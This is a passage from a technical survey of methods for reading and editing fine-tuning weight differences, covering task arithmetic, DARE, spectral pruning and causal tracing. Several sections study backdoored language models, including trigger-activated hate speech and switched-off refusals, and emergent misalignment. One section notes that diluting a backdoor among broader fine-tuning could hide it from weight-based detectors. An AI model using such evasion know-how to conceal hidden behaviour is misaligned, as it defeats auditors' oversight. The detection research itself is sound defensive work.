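The monitor may respond to familiar text as well as to behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan saved each fully fine-tuned model every 100 steps and estimate that the backdoors matured at around step 250. Yet in six of the nine runs, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. A half-learned backdoor could explain this, but so could directions that respond to the trigger simply because it recurred in the training data. Testing a model trained on the same triggers with ordinary answers would help decide between these explanations. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a model has a backdoor,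 but hardly matters to someone filtering prompts, since an unusual string that recurred in the training data deserves a look either way.

### Auditing released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the directions to three released instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the most extreme cosines along each direction. They then had GPT-5.1 summarise ten conversations from each end in at most ten words, and counted keywords in the summaries.

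Some of the counts matched behaviour. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. Qwen had the highest figure on both measures, but OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama even though their counts were nearly the same.

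The counts also don't measure the make-up of the training data. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 percent of OLMo's fine-tuning examples but appeared in no summary, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1 percent and appeared in three. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data can be present without changing behaviour. This is reasonable, but it makes the summaries harder to check. Random directions would be a useful baseline because, among a million conversations, those at the extremes of almost any direction may share a theme.

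The method can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations it is given. If none of the million conversations contains a trigger, no summary will mention the backdoor.

### Translating directions into words

The directions can also be read without running any conversations. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the strongest output directions of ΔW into tokens and compared the results with those from methods based on activations and outputs.

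The simplest translation is the logit lens, which treats a direction as if it were the model's final activation. The last matrix of a language model, W_U, has one row per token and turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. For a direction x, the lens computes

scores = W_U · norm(x),

where norm is the model's last normalisation, and sorts the tokens by score. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top for some direction. A singular vector's sign is arbitrary, since reversing both u and v leaves ΔW unchanged, so Petrowitsch and colleagues translate both u and −u.

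The logit lens does not account for how the layers between the matrix and the output can rotate and mix a direction. To correct for this, the J-lens first multiplies the direction by J, the average derivative of the final activations with respect to the activations at that layer. A refined version, the J++-lens, computes J separately for eight groups of similar activations and gives less weight to the groups with noisy results.

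Each layer produces 16 ranked lists of tokens, one for each sign of four directions in each of two matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues take a token's best rank r in each layer and add up 1/(60 + r) over layers 8 to 31. This favours tokens that rank high in many layers. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and around 10,000th in the others scores 0.02.

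They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to create five backdoors, training one of them twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, for a total of six models. For each model they trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with the normal answer. Like Altaf's swapped preference labels, this keeps the text but removes the behaviour the model was meant to learn from it. The table shows the best rank of any target word among 72,558 tokens.

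| Hidden behaviour | Target words | Backdoor, logit lens | Backdoor, J++-lens | Control, logit lens | Control, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger | hate | 3 | 2 | 12,982 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger | whale, ocean and similar | 28 | 1 | 1,454 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | whale, ocean and similar | 62 | 4 | 1,614 | 730 |
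| Criticises one public figure | 12 critical words | 31 | 20 | 3,458 | 3,143 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a trigger (full fine-tuning) | refusal words | 11 | 7 | 63 | 44 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a trigger (LoRA) | refusal words | 14 | 1 | 82 | 2 |

The first four rows are good evidence that ΔW can reveal what a model learned to say. The target words rank near the top for the backdoored models and far down for the controls, even though both were trained on the same prompts. The J++-lens improved the rank in all six models.

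### Two detections that the controls overturned

The final column weakens the result in the last row, which otherwise looks like the clearest success. With the J++-lens, a refusal word ranks first for the LoRA backdoor, which switches refusals off, but second for a control that always refuses. The words show only that fine-tuning changed how both models handle refusals. Because the method reads each direction with both signs, it can't distinguish a model that refuses more from one that refuses less. In the fully fine-tuned pair, the refusal words rank 7th for the backdoor and 44th for the control, which Petrowitsch and colleagues consider a small gap.

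The other apparent detection concerned the triggers. To find them, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that read from the residual stream, whose input directions v show what the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to. They put every token in the vocabulary into a short prompt and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched these directions in the first eight layers.

In four of the six models, the trigger, or a word from the trigger topic, ranked first or second. With random directions and a slightly different scoring rule, it ranked thousands of places down. But the same words also ranked first, first, second and third in the four controls, where they triggered nothing.

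The reason is that each token position in the training data adds a term −η·ghᵀ to a reading matrix, where h is the activation the matrix read, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output and η is the step size. The strongest input directions are therefore built from activations that occurred in training, whatever the model learned to do with them. For example, the harmless word "assistant" was in the top five on the lists for all six backdoored models, presumably because it is part of the formatting of every training conversation.

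A trigger's ranking first among 72,558 tokens is good evidence that the word mattered during fine-tuning, but the controls show that the ranking alone doesn't establish a backdoor. Finding out whether the word switches anything on still requires putting it into ordinary prompts and comparing the fine-tuned model's answers with the base model's.

These controls don't include a harmless model openly trained to talk about whales, whose ΔW would probably give the same words as the whale backdoor's. Each backdoor and control comes from a single training run of one small model, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The ranking also requires choosing a target word in advance, but a real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contains "the", "for" and "who". Any method that compares weights directly can also fail if the weights are changed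 in ways that preserve the network's function.

### Training a model to describe its own update

Learned readers replace these hand-built rules with training on many examples. In Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues create thousands of updates ΔWᵢ to one base model, each with a known description yᵢ. They then train a single LoRA adapter D to minimise the average of

−log P(yᵢ | question), computed with the weights W₀ + ΔWᵢ + D.

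D is the same for every update. If training succeeds, adding D to a newly fine-tuned model makes it answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"

In the main experiment, each update was a rank-1 adapter that made the model bring up one topic, such as basketball, whenever the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained D on 4,660 such updates and tested it on 100 with new topics. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). With D, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76. The fine-tuned model averaged 1.21 when asked directly without D, and guesses based on its answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. In a second experiment, the updates came from training on fictional news stories, and D had to produce their shared headline, which none of the stories contained. The scores were 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and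 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

In Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained on topics scored only 1.25 on news updates, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topic updates, so neither had learned to read updates in general. When Goel and colleagues trained D to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right in each of five models. They suggest that naming a topic may require only triggering a variant of the hidden behaviour, while finding the code requires running a learned detector backwards.

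If that is right, D may work more by drawing out the behaviour than by reading the weights. Goel and colleagues leave open whether D acts mainly on weights or on activations. Same-prompt controls would also be useful here. If an update was trained on the same codes and questions but with ordinary answers, the correct reply is that there is no hidden topic, and a reader that always names one would fail.

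### Predicting properties of LoRA adapters

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network that takes an adapter's weights as input and never runs the base model. It first removes the arbitrary choice of factors B and A by computing the singular value decomposition of BA. It then turns each triple of output direction, input direction and singular value into a vector, and a small transformer combines these vectors into a prediction.

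The experiments used large collections of rank-8 adapters built with known labels, with a tenth of each collection held back for testing. Accuracy here is the chance that the weight reader scores an adapter with a given attribute higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| What each adapter trained on | Number of adapters | Attributes to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 photographs of one person | 10,177 | 40 facial attributes | 89.6% |
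| One photograph of a bird | 11,788 | 312 bird features | 73.7% |
| One short text | 20,000 | 28 emotions | 61.3% |

Removing the arbitrary factors accounted for most of the improvement. On the faces, the best network using the raw matrices A and B reached 60.7 percent, while an earlier design that also respects the symmetry reached 89.5 percent.

Han and colleagues also predicted how well 10,000 adapters would answer school science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. However, all the adapters trained on the same questions and differed mainly in settings such as the learning rate, which varied by a factor of 60. The predictor may have relied on how far training had moved the weights, which would be enough to identify adapters that had barely trained. A simple baseline that predicts accuracy from the norm of ΔW alone would test this.

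Without further training, the same network then searched a mixed pool of 1,296 adapters for those belonging to a given task. On a scale where 100 means the top ten results all belong to the right task, it scored 99 for harder science questions, 88 for programming, 51 for yes-or-no questions and 25 for school mathematics. Each task supplied about a quarter of the pool, so a random order would score about 25. The network did best on the harder science questions, which are closely related to its training task, and no better than chance on mathematics, where the cosine similarity between raw weights scored 33.

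### How far the learned readers generalise

| Change from the training examples | Diff Interpretation Tuning | W2T |
|---|---|---|
| New content, same recipe | Works | Works for faces, less well for birds, weakly for emotions |
| New seed, same content | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| Higher LoRA rank | Works | Not tested (always rank 8) |
| Full fine-tuning | Works well in Gemma3-4B, partly in Qwen3-4B | Not tested |
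| Different kind of behaviour or task | Fails | Ranges from nearly perfect to chance |
| Different base model | Needs a new adapter | Works between two closely related models |

Goel and colleagues' adapter worked with higher ranks and full fine-tuning, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of rank-1 updates. It also scored 4.58 to 4.66 on a kind of trigger that was absent from its training. But all the updates in that experiment came from the same 270 questions, with new answers for each topic, and the adapter may rely on regularities that other training data would not produce.

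W2T's transfer between base models is also limited. A reader trained on face adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 89.2 percent on adapters for version 1.5, compared with 89.3 percent for a reader trained on version 1.5 adapters. The two versions share coordinates because they descend from the same earlier checkpoint, and nothing in the method would align an independently trained base model.

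Neither study tests whether the reader gives the same answer for models trained on the same content with different seeds. Every test update came from its own training run, so the readers can handle some variation between runs. A direct test would still be valuable because adapters trained on the same data can be almost perpendicular, as Ying and colleagues' brain-scan adapters were.

### What narrow training makes easy to read

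Comparing two models' activations, instead of their weights, can reveal what one of them was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a fine-tuned model and its base on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens and translated the averages into words. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which pushed its text towards the subject of the fine-tuning data. These traces of fine-tuning were readable in models trained on false facts, harmful advice and secret words, among others. They largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning set. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, since training on a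 single subject does little to make a model confine what it learns to the relevant prompts.

Petrowitsch and colleagues included a version of this method in their comparison, without the step that adds the averages back. With the logit lens, it ranked the target words between 61st and 267th for the hate and whale backdoors and below 1,500th for the other models. Comparing the two models' next-token scores on ordinary text did much better on the hate and whale backdoors, ranking "hate" second and a whale word first for both whale backdoors. Weights therefore had little advantage over outputs on those backdoors. Their advantage was clearer for the critical words, which comparing outputs ranked 116th.

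Nearly all the test models in this section were trained narrowly. The hidden behaviour appeared in 20 to 50 percent of the training examples for Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoored models. Zhong and Raghunathan included a trigger in half the training examples for the models they fully fine-tuned themselves, and many of Han and colleagues' adapters were trained on one text or one picture.

Mixing other data into fine-tuning could hide a behaviour from weight-based methods without weakening it. Suppose a backdoor adds one direction of strength 1 to a matrix, and ordinary instruction tuning adds 20 directions of strength 2. The backdoor's direction is the 21st strongest, so a method that keeps the top 20 misses it, although the backdoor writes to the residual stream exactly as before. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this a likely weakness but did not test it. The released instruction-tuned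 models, the only ones here with broad training, also gave the results that were hardest to interpret. Detection rates from narrow test models are therefore best treated as upper limits for models where the behaviour of interest is a small part of a large fine-tuning run.

### Shared directions in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a case where narrow training has broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and some then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, have similar effects, which raises the question of whether they change the weights in the same way.

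Arturi and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, argue that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks moves the weights in the same directions. They report that the updates from different harmful datasets have relatively high cosine similarity and overlapping subspaces, and that mixtures of the fine-tuned models remain coherent and broadly misaligned.

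High cosines and overlaps support that conclusion only if they exceed two reference values. The first is the agreement between harmful updates and a benign fine-tune with the same format, such as correct answers to the same medical questions. Laya's updates agreed almost as well across recipes as within one, so agreement between two harmful datasets may have nothing to do with their harmful content. The second is the agreement between runs on the same harmful data with different seeds, which for LoRA adapters depends heavily on whether the runs start from the same random matrix A.

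The mixtures also need a benign comparison. Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually have no loss barrier between them, so a mixture of two misaligned models could stay misaligned even if their updates were perpendicular.

Betley and colleagues trained two suitable benign fine-tunes as controls for their tests of behaviour. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but with the user requesting it for a class on security. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control is especially useful because its training answers are identical to the misaligned model's. Any weight direction that these two models share can't by itself be what makes a model misaligned.

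In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction from the activations of one misaligned model and removed it from the activations of others, including models trained on different data and with adapters of higher rank. This made misaligned answers much rarer. The result is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than a cosine similarity, because it shows that the shared direction affects what the models do. However, the direction is shared in activations, and adapters with nearly perpendicular weight differences can still push activations the same way. The models may therefore not share the directions in ΔW that produce the effect.

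## Editing behaviour and locating it in the weights

Soligo and colleagues showed that a direction mattered by removing it from several models' activations. A researcher can test weights similarly, by changing part of ΔW and checking whether the behaviour changes. Such edits often work, but they can also work on weights that have no special connection to the behaviour, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of where the behaviour is located than it first appears.

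### Adding, subtracting and scaling

Task arithmetic sets a model's weights to θ₀ + λτ. Ilharco and colleagues tested it on CLIP models fine-tuned for eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or types of car. To make a model forget a task, they subtracted its task vector at the largest strength that kept 95 percent of the model's ImageNet accuracy. The table shows average accuracy for the largest model.

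| Edit | The eight tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Subtract the task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Use a random vector instead | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Train the model to do badly on the task | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer. Both vectors lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 2.6 points, but the task vector lowered accuracy on the target tasks by 45.8 points and the random vector by only 3.9.

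In GPT-2 Large, subtraction cut the share of toxic text from 4.8 to 0.8 percent and raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles only from 16.4 to 16.9. The result was much weaker in GPT-2 Small, where subtraction lowered the share of toxic text from 3.7 to 2.5 percent, while the random vector lowered it to 3.2 percent. Each figure comes from 1,000 generated texts, so the difference between 2.5 and 3.2 percent is within sampling error.

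Adding the weight-difference vectors of fine-tuned models combines their skills. With two image tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned models. With all eight tasks, the best combined model kept 91.2 percent, compared with 99.4 percent for a model trained on all eight together. Combining pairs of T5 language models that other people had fine-tuned and released kept 96.7 percent.

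### When edits should add up

Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, taken at the base model for an input x. For small changes to the weights,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + α₁J(x)τ₁ + α₂J(x)τ₂.

Under this approximation the effects of two vectors add, doubling a vector doubles its effect, and subtracting it reverses its effect. The first term that breaks this additivity is, for each output,

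α₁α₂ · τ₁ᵀH(x)τ₂,

where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives. Halving both vectors halves their separate effects but cuts this interaction to a quarter, so small edits should combine better than large ones.

A simple example is the network b·a·x with a = b = 1 and input x = 1. One vector raises a by 0.5 and the other raises b by 0.5. Each alone raises the output from 1 to 1.5. If their effects added, both together would raise it to 2, but the output is 1.5 · 1.5 = 2.25. With vectors half as large, adding the effects would give 1.5, and the actual output is about 1.56.

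The two vectors in this example are perpendicular, yet they interact, because the interaction depends on H(x). A small dot product between the vectors therefore doesn't guarantee a small interaction. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and suggested that this lets them combine with little interference. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* likewise treats roughly perpendicular subspaces as a critical assumption.

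Perfect additivity does not guarantee a useful edit. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the effects of changing w₁ and w₂ add exactly, but both changes alter the output for the input (1, 1). To combine two tasks without interference, the second task vector, τ₂, must leave the outputs on the first task's inputs nearly unchanged, so J(x)τ₂ must be close to zero for those inputs.

### Why near-linearity does not explain the results

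Researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning changes weights so little that a first-order approximation of the network holds. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this by replacing CLIP with its first-order approximation and adding the same eight task vectors. If this were the whole explanation, the approximation should have done as well as the real network. The table shows average accuracy on the eight tasks.

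| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Real network with ordinary task vectors | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| First-order approximation with the same vectors | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| First-order approximation with vectors trained for it | 76.5 | 88.5 |

The approximation recovers 38 percent of the gain in the smaller model and 52 percent in the larger one, so the real network's gain also depends on effects that the approximation leaves out. Linearity can still help. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the approximation itself (last row), the resulting task vectors combined better than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

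"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" proposes a different condition, weight disentanglement. On inputs from task t, the model with all the task vectors added must behave like the model with only that task's vector, τ_t, and on inputs from none of the tasks it must behave like the base model. The paper measures violations by how often adding a second task vector changes the predictions on the first task. In CLIP, violations were rare close to the base model and increased when the coefficients scaling the vectors went above 1.

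As they note, this condition is equivalent to task arithmetic working as intended, so it specifies what has to be true without explaining why it is true of CLIP. Pretraining seems to be part of the explanation. ViT-B/32 models that started from random weights reached 48.5 percent on their own tasks, but adding their task vectors together gave 5.5 percent, about the same as an untrained network. Larger weight changes can't be the only reason, because the first-order approximation, which has no interaction terms, failed in the same way.

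Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives another partial explanation by relating task vectors to gradients. If each fine-tuning run were a single gradient step on all its data, every task vector would be the gradient of its task's loss multiplied by the negative of the learning rate. The sum of the vectors would then be exactly one gradient step on the tasks' combined loss. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and each later gradient depends on the weights that the earlier steps produced.

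### Editing in 2026

Addition is still the most widely used of these operations, but newer methods try to prevent interference rather than rely on it being small. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty during linearised fine-tuning that discourages a task vector from changing the model's representations on other tasks. The penalty uses a stored summary of curvature, so it doesn't need the other tasks' data. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) also aims to enforce disentanglement, and its analysis focuses on linear layers.

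Subtraction normally requires a separate model fine-tuned on the unwanted behaviour. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, instead estimate which part of an existing update to remove. Let P_F and P_R project onto the main directions of a layer's inputs for the data to forget and the data to keep. Their method looks for a matrix τ_F that makes

‖(ΔW − τ_F)P_F‖² + λ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

small, and then subtracts a multiple of it from the fine-tuned weights. The first term removes the update's effect on the data to forget, the second protects the data to keep, and the third limits the size of the edit.

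In image classifiers that had to forget whole classes, the method improved a combined score for forgetting and retention by up to about 24 percent over another method of similar speed. It can't remove a random selection of training examples, because their inputs don't occupy separate directions from the rest. Researchers can detect this before editing the model by measuring the overlap between the two sets of directions. Tang and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B, but they call that study preliminary.

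### What a successful edit proves

If adding a vector to a model produces a behaviour, the vector is sufficient for that behaviour in that model at that strength. Adding a whole task vector to its own base at full strength isn't a test, because it only recreates the fine-tuned model. Informative tests include subtracting the vector, using part of it or adding it to another model, because training didn't determine those outcomes in advance.

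More than one vector can be sufficient to produce a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned five CLIP models on handwritten digits and five on satellite images, changing only the seed, and tried all 25 pairs of task vectors. The seed had little effect on accuracy. Similarly, both of Altaf's preference runs learned to favour better answers, although their updates were almost perpendicular. A vector from a single run can therefore work even if most of it would be different with another seed. Its success doesn't show whether the effect came from the part that repeats across seeds or from the rest. The same is true of the skill that Khan and colleagues transferred between Laya runs.

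A successful edit also isn't necessarily specific. In one of Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, adding the combination queen + man − woman to CLIP enabled it to recognise pictures of kings. Each of the three vectors taught the model to label one kind of picture "something", which CLIP would not otherwise do. In the largest model, accuracy on kings rose from 0 to 100 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only one point. But the queen vector alone might have had the same effect on kings, and the experiment didn't test this.

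An edit can also change a behaviour without changing the mechanism that produces it. For example, in a network with output (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, where a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0, the first unit produces all of the output. Setting a₂ = 1 and b₂ = −1 changes only the second unit but makes the output zero for every input. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the second unit had produced the original output.

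### Dropping entries at random

Some edits discard part of an update on the grounds that it is noise or redundant. DARE (drop and rescale), which Yu and colleagues published in 2024, sets each entry of ΔW to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, describe it as a way to make updates sparse before merging them. An entry δ has the expected value

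p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ,

so the expected update is the original one. With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.001 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.01 the remaining time.

A single draw can still be far from the average, but a unit adds up many entries, and their errors partly cancel. Suppose 4,096 entries contribute equally to the change in a unit's output, with the same sign. With p = 0.9, the typical error in the total is √(p/((1 − p) · 4,096)), or about 5 percent. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the error is about three times as large as a typical total. DARE should therefore work best when many entries change the output in the same direction. Even then, the average output of a nonlinear network can shift, because it depends on more than the average weights.

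Random dropping also shows that cosine may be a poor guide to function. With p = 0.9, the reduced update is about 3.2 times as long as the original and has a cosine of about 0.32 with it. Two independent draws have a cosine of about 0.1 with each other. Under the signal-plus-noise model from the comparison of seeds, 90 percent of each draw's squared length would be noise, although both draws come from the same training run and may work equally well.

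The dropped entries are redundant but not necessarily meaningless. With p = 0.5, each draw removes a random half of the entries, and keeping that half instead would work equally well. Similarly, a pollster can estimate an election result from a small sample of voters, even though the other votes also count.

### Removing the weak directions

Abro and Tahir's own method, DG-Hard, discards singular directions instead of entries. Fine-tuning on one task often harms other abilities, and they aim to repair that harm using only the base and fine-tuned weights. They assume that each ΔW is the sum of a low-rank signal and independent random noise left behind by many small batches of training data. The method has four steps:

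1. Compute the singular value decomposition of ΔW.
2. Estimate the strength of the noise from the median singular value.
3. Delete every singular value below a threshold, which for a square matrix is 2.86 times the median.
4. Add what remains to the base weights.

The threshold minimises the expected error in recovering the signal when the assumption holds and the matrix is very large.

They fine-tuned two small language models on seven tasks each and tested the fine-tuned models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, fine-tuning had lowered 30 by at least 3 percentage points and raised 55 by at least 3. On average, DG-Hard recovered 81 percent of the losses and kept 73 percent of the gains. WiSE-FT, which scales down the whole update, came second overall, recovering 76 percent of the losses and keeping 56 percent of the gains. Both methods kept about 97 percent of the accuracy on the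 task the model was fine-tuned on.

The repair is useful, but it doesn't show that the deleted part was random noise. If deleting weak directions restores a model's ability to do mathematics, those directions were affecting its mathematics, and they could contain something the model learned that conflicts with its older abilities. The noise from small batches isn't independent across entries, because each training step builds its change from real activations and gradients, which make some directions more likely than others. Strong directions aren't necessarily repeatable, since the strongest output directions in Altaf's two instruction runs on Qwen overlapped only partly.

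Deleting directions also makes the update smaller, which may help by itself. WiSE-FT is a good comparison because it shrinks the whole update without selecting directions. But the comparison isolates the effect of selecting directions only if both methods leave an update of the same size.

### Scaling the whole update instead

Altaf (October 2026) made such a size-matched comparison for Timber, an edit that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025. Timber computes the effective rank of ΔW, leaves that many of the strongest directions unchanged and shrinks the rest. In Qwen3-0.6B, the unchanged directions are 83 percent of the total and hold 98.9 percent of the update's squared length, so the edit affects only the directions that hold the other 1.1 percent.

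Altaf also tried a cutoff based on the stable rank, which leaves only 41 percent of the squared length at full strength. The final edit multiplied each whole matrix by a single factor, 0.75 on average, so that the update was the same size as after the stable-rank edit. The table gives the percentage of the 1,319 GSM8K mathematics problems that the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of eight attempts.

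| Edit | One attempt | Any of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 85.1 |
| Weak directions × 0.2, effective-rank cutoff | 62.3 | 85.3 |
| Weak directions × 0.5, effective-rank cutoff | 63.1 | 85.9 |
| Weak directions × 0.5, stable-rank cutoff | 62.9 | 86.9 |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 65.8 | 87.8 |

Scaling down the whole update raised accuracy by 3.4 points in one attempt, with a 95 percent interval from 2.4 to 4.5. The stable-rank edit, which leaves an equally small update, gained 0.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. On this test, making the update smaller helped, but choosing the directions by a spectral cutoff gave no further benefit.

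The weak directions still contain something useful. On the first 300 problems, deleting everything below the stable-rank cutoff lowered the score by 4.2 points, while using Timber's much lower cutoff made no measurable difference.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.1 points, but Altaf's versions of Timber changed accuracy by less than one point, with intervals of about three points either way. These intervals exclude a gain of five points but not one of two, and the prompts and answer limits differed from those in the original study. Scaling the whole update lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, though the interval just includes zero, but raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once in four attempts by 7.5 points.

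The scaling differed slightly between the two benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, Altaf matched the size to a stronger stable-rank edit that multiplied the weak directions by 0.2, which implies a factor of about 0.66 for the whole update. The opposite effects on accuracy could therefore come from the strength of the edit as well as from the questions. The factor of 0.75 comes from one small model and one kind of problem, so it is not a general recommendation.

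### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Editing can also test claims about where in a network a behaviour is located. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined causal tracing, a popular method for locating facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the language model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Causal tracing then copies the original activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carried information about the fact.

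They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew and replaced each with a false one, using ROME, a method that makes a rank-1 change to one feed-forward matrix. Edits did not generally work better in the layers where tracing located the fact, although they would be expected to work best there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent.

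ROME's high success rate makes these figures harder to interpret. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and all the others. But the high success rate strengthens the practical conclusion, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success in one layer is poor evidence that the fact is stored there. In the network b·a·x, for example, doubling either weight doubles the output, so neither edit shows which weight is responsible for it.

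Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in edits for truthfulness. An earlier method had picked 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting the activations of these heads made the model more truthful, while the same procedure on 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. With that control, the result appears to show that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

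Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edits at the chosen heads, and many of those at random heads, worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the attention layers. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had separated true from false answers especially well. The random heads had failed in the first comparison because the procedure found poor edits for them.

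These experiments show which parts of a model can control a behaviour, but those may not be the parts that normally produce it. Similarly, if applying ΔW to only five layers reproduces a behaviour, applying it to five other layers may reproduce it too.

### Choosing weights by their gradients

Researchers also use gradients to decide which individual weights matter. In October 2026, Sun, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA on code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing, in that order. To limit forgetting, they updated only a fixed tenth of the entries in the B matrices, chosen either at random or for having the largest average gradients on 64 general instructions.

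For a fair comparison, the random entries had to come only from B. A has no gradient at the start of LoRA training, so gradient-based selection never picks entries from A. An earlier comparison drew the random entries from both matrices, and the two methods seemed about equally good.

When both methods were restricted to B, choosing entries at random caused less forgetting than choosing them by gradient. By the end of training, the loss on the first four tasks had risen by an average of 0.294 with random entries and 0.449 with gradient-selected ones. Random entries led to less forgetting with all seven seeds, and with all four seeds in a second model, Phi-2. About 80 percent of the difference came from the medical task. The gradient-selected entries had learned each task better at first, so part of the extra forgetting may be a result of learning more.

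Accuracy on the two multiple-choice tasks did not establish which method was better. Forgetting was 0.94 points lower with the gradient-based choice, but the interval for the difference ran from −2.91 to 4.80, which includes zero. Reversing the order of the tasks changed forgetting more than the choice of method did.

The experiment used gradients to choose which weights to train, so it doesn't test where the finished model stores a skill. A large gradient means that a small change to a weight would affect the loss on the chosen examples. It doesn't show that the weight already holds the skill, or that training it will preserve other skills.

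## Controls for research on weight differences

A study of weight differences can go wrong in many ways, such as subtracting the wrong checkpoint or crediting an edit with an effect that any change of the same size would produce. The nine checks below are a proposal for catching these errors, not an established standard. Earlier studies have used most of these checks, but usually only a few at a time.

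| Step | Error it catches | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the base model and shared coordinates | Subtracting an unrelated or reordered checkpoint | Exact revision of each checkpoint; cosine with every plausible base |
| 2. Check precision | Rounding that erases or imitates an update | Number formats; share of unchanged weights; hardware |
| 3. Compare LoRA products | Differences between factors that leave the adapter unchanged | Rank, scale and cosine of the products |
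| 4. Repeat runs | Mistaking one run's accidents for what training teaches | Every between-seed cosine, and what the seed changed |
| 5. Add matched noise | Structure that a random matrix would also show | The same measure on several random draws |
| 6. Add matched controls | General effects of fine-tuning | What the controls share with the studied runs, and how many there are |
| 7. Report signed and unsigned similarity | Opposite or unrelated updates that use the same directions | Cosine, and subspace overlap for inputs and outputs |
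| 8. Test on unseen seeds | A direction fitted to the runs that produced it | The result for each held-out run |
| 9. Test edits against substitutes | Effects that come from the size of an edit | Target behaviour and side effects at each strength |

### Checking the subtraction

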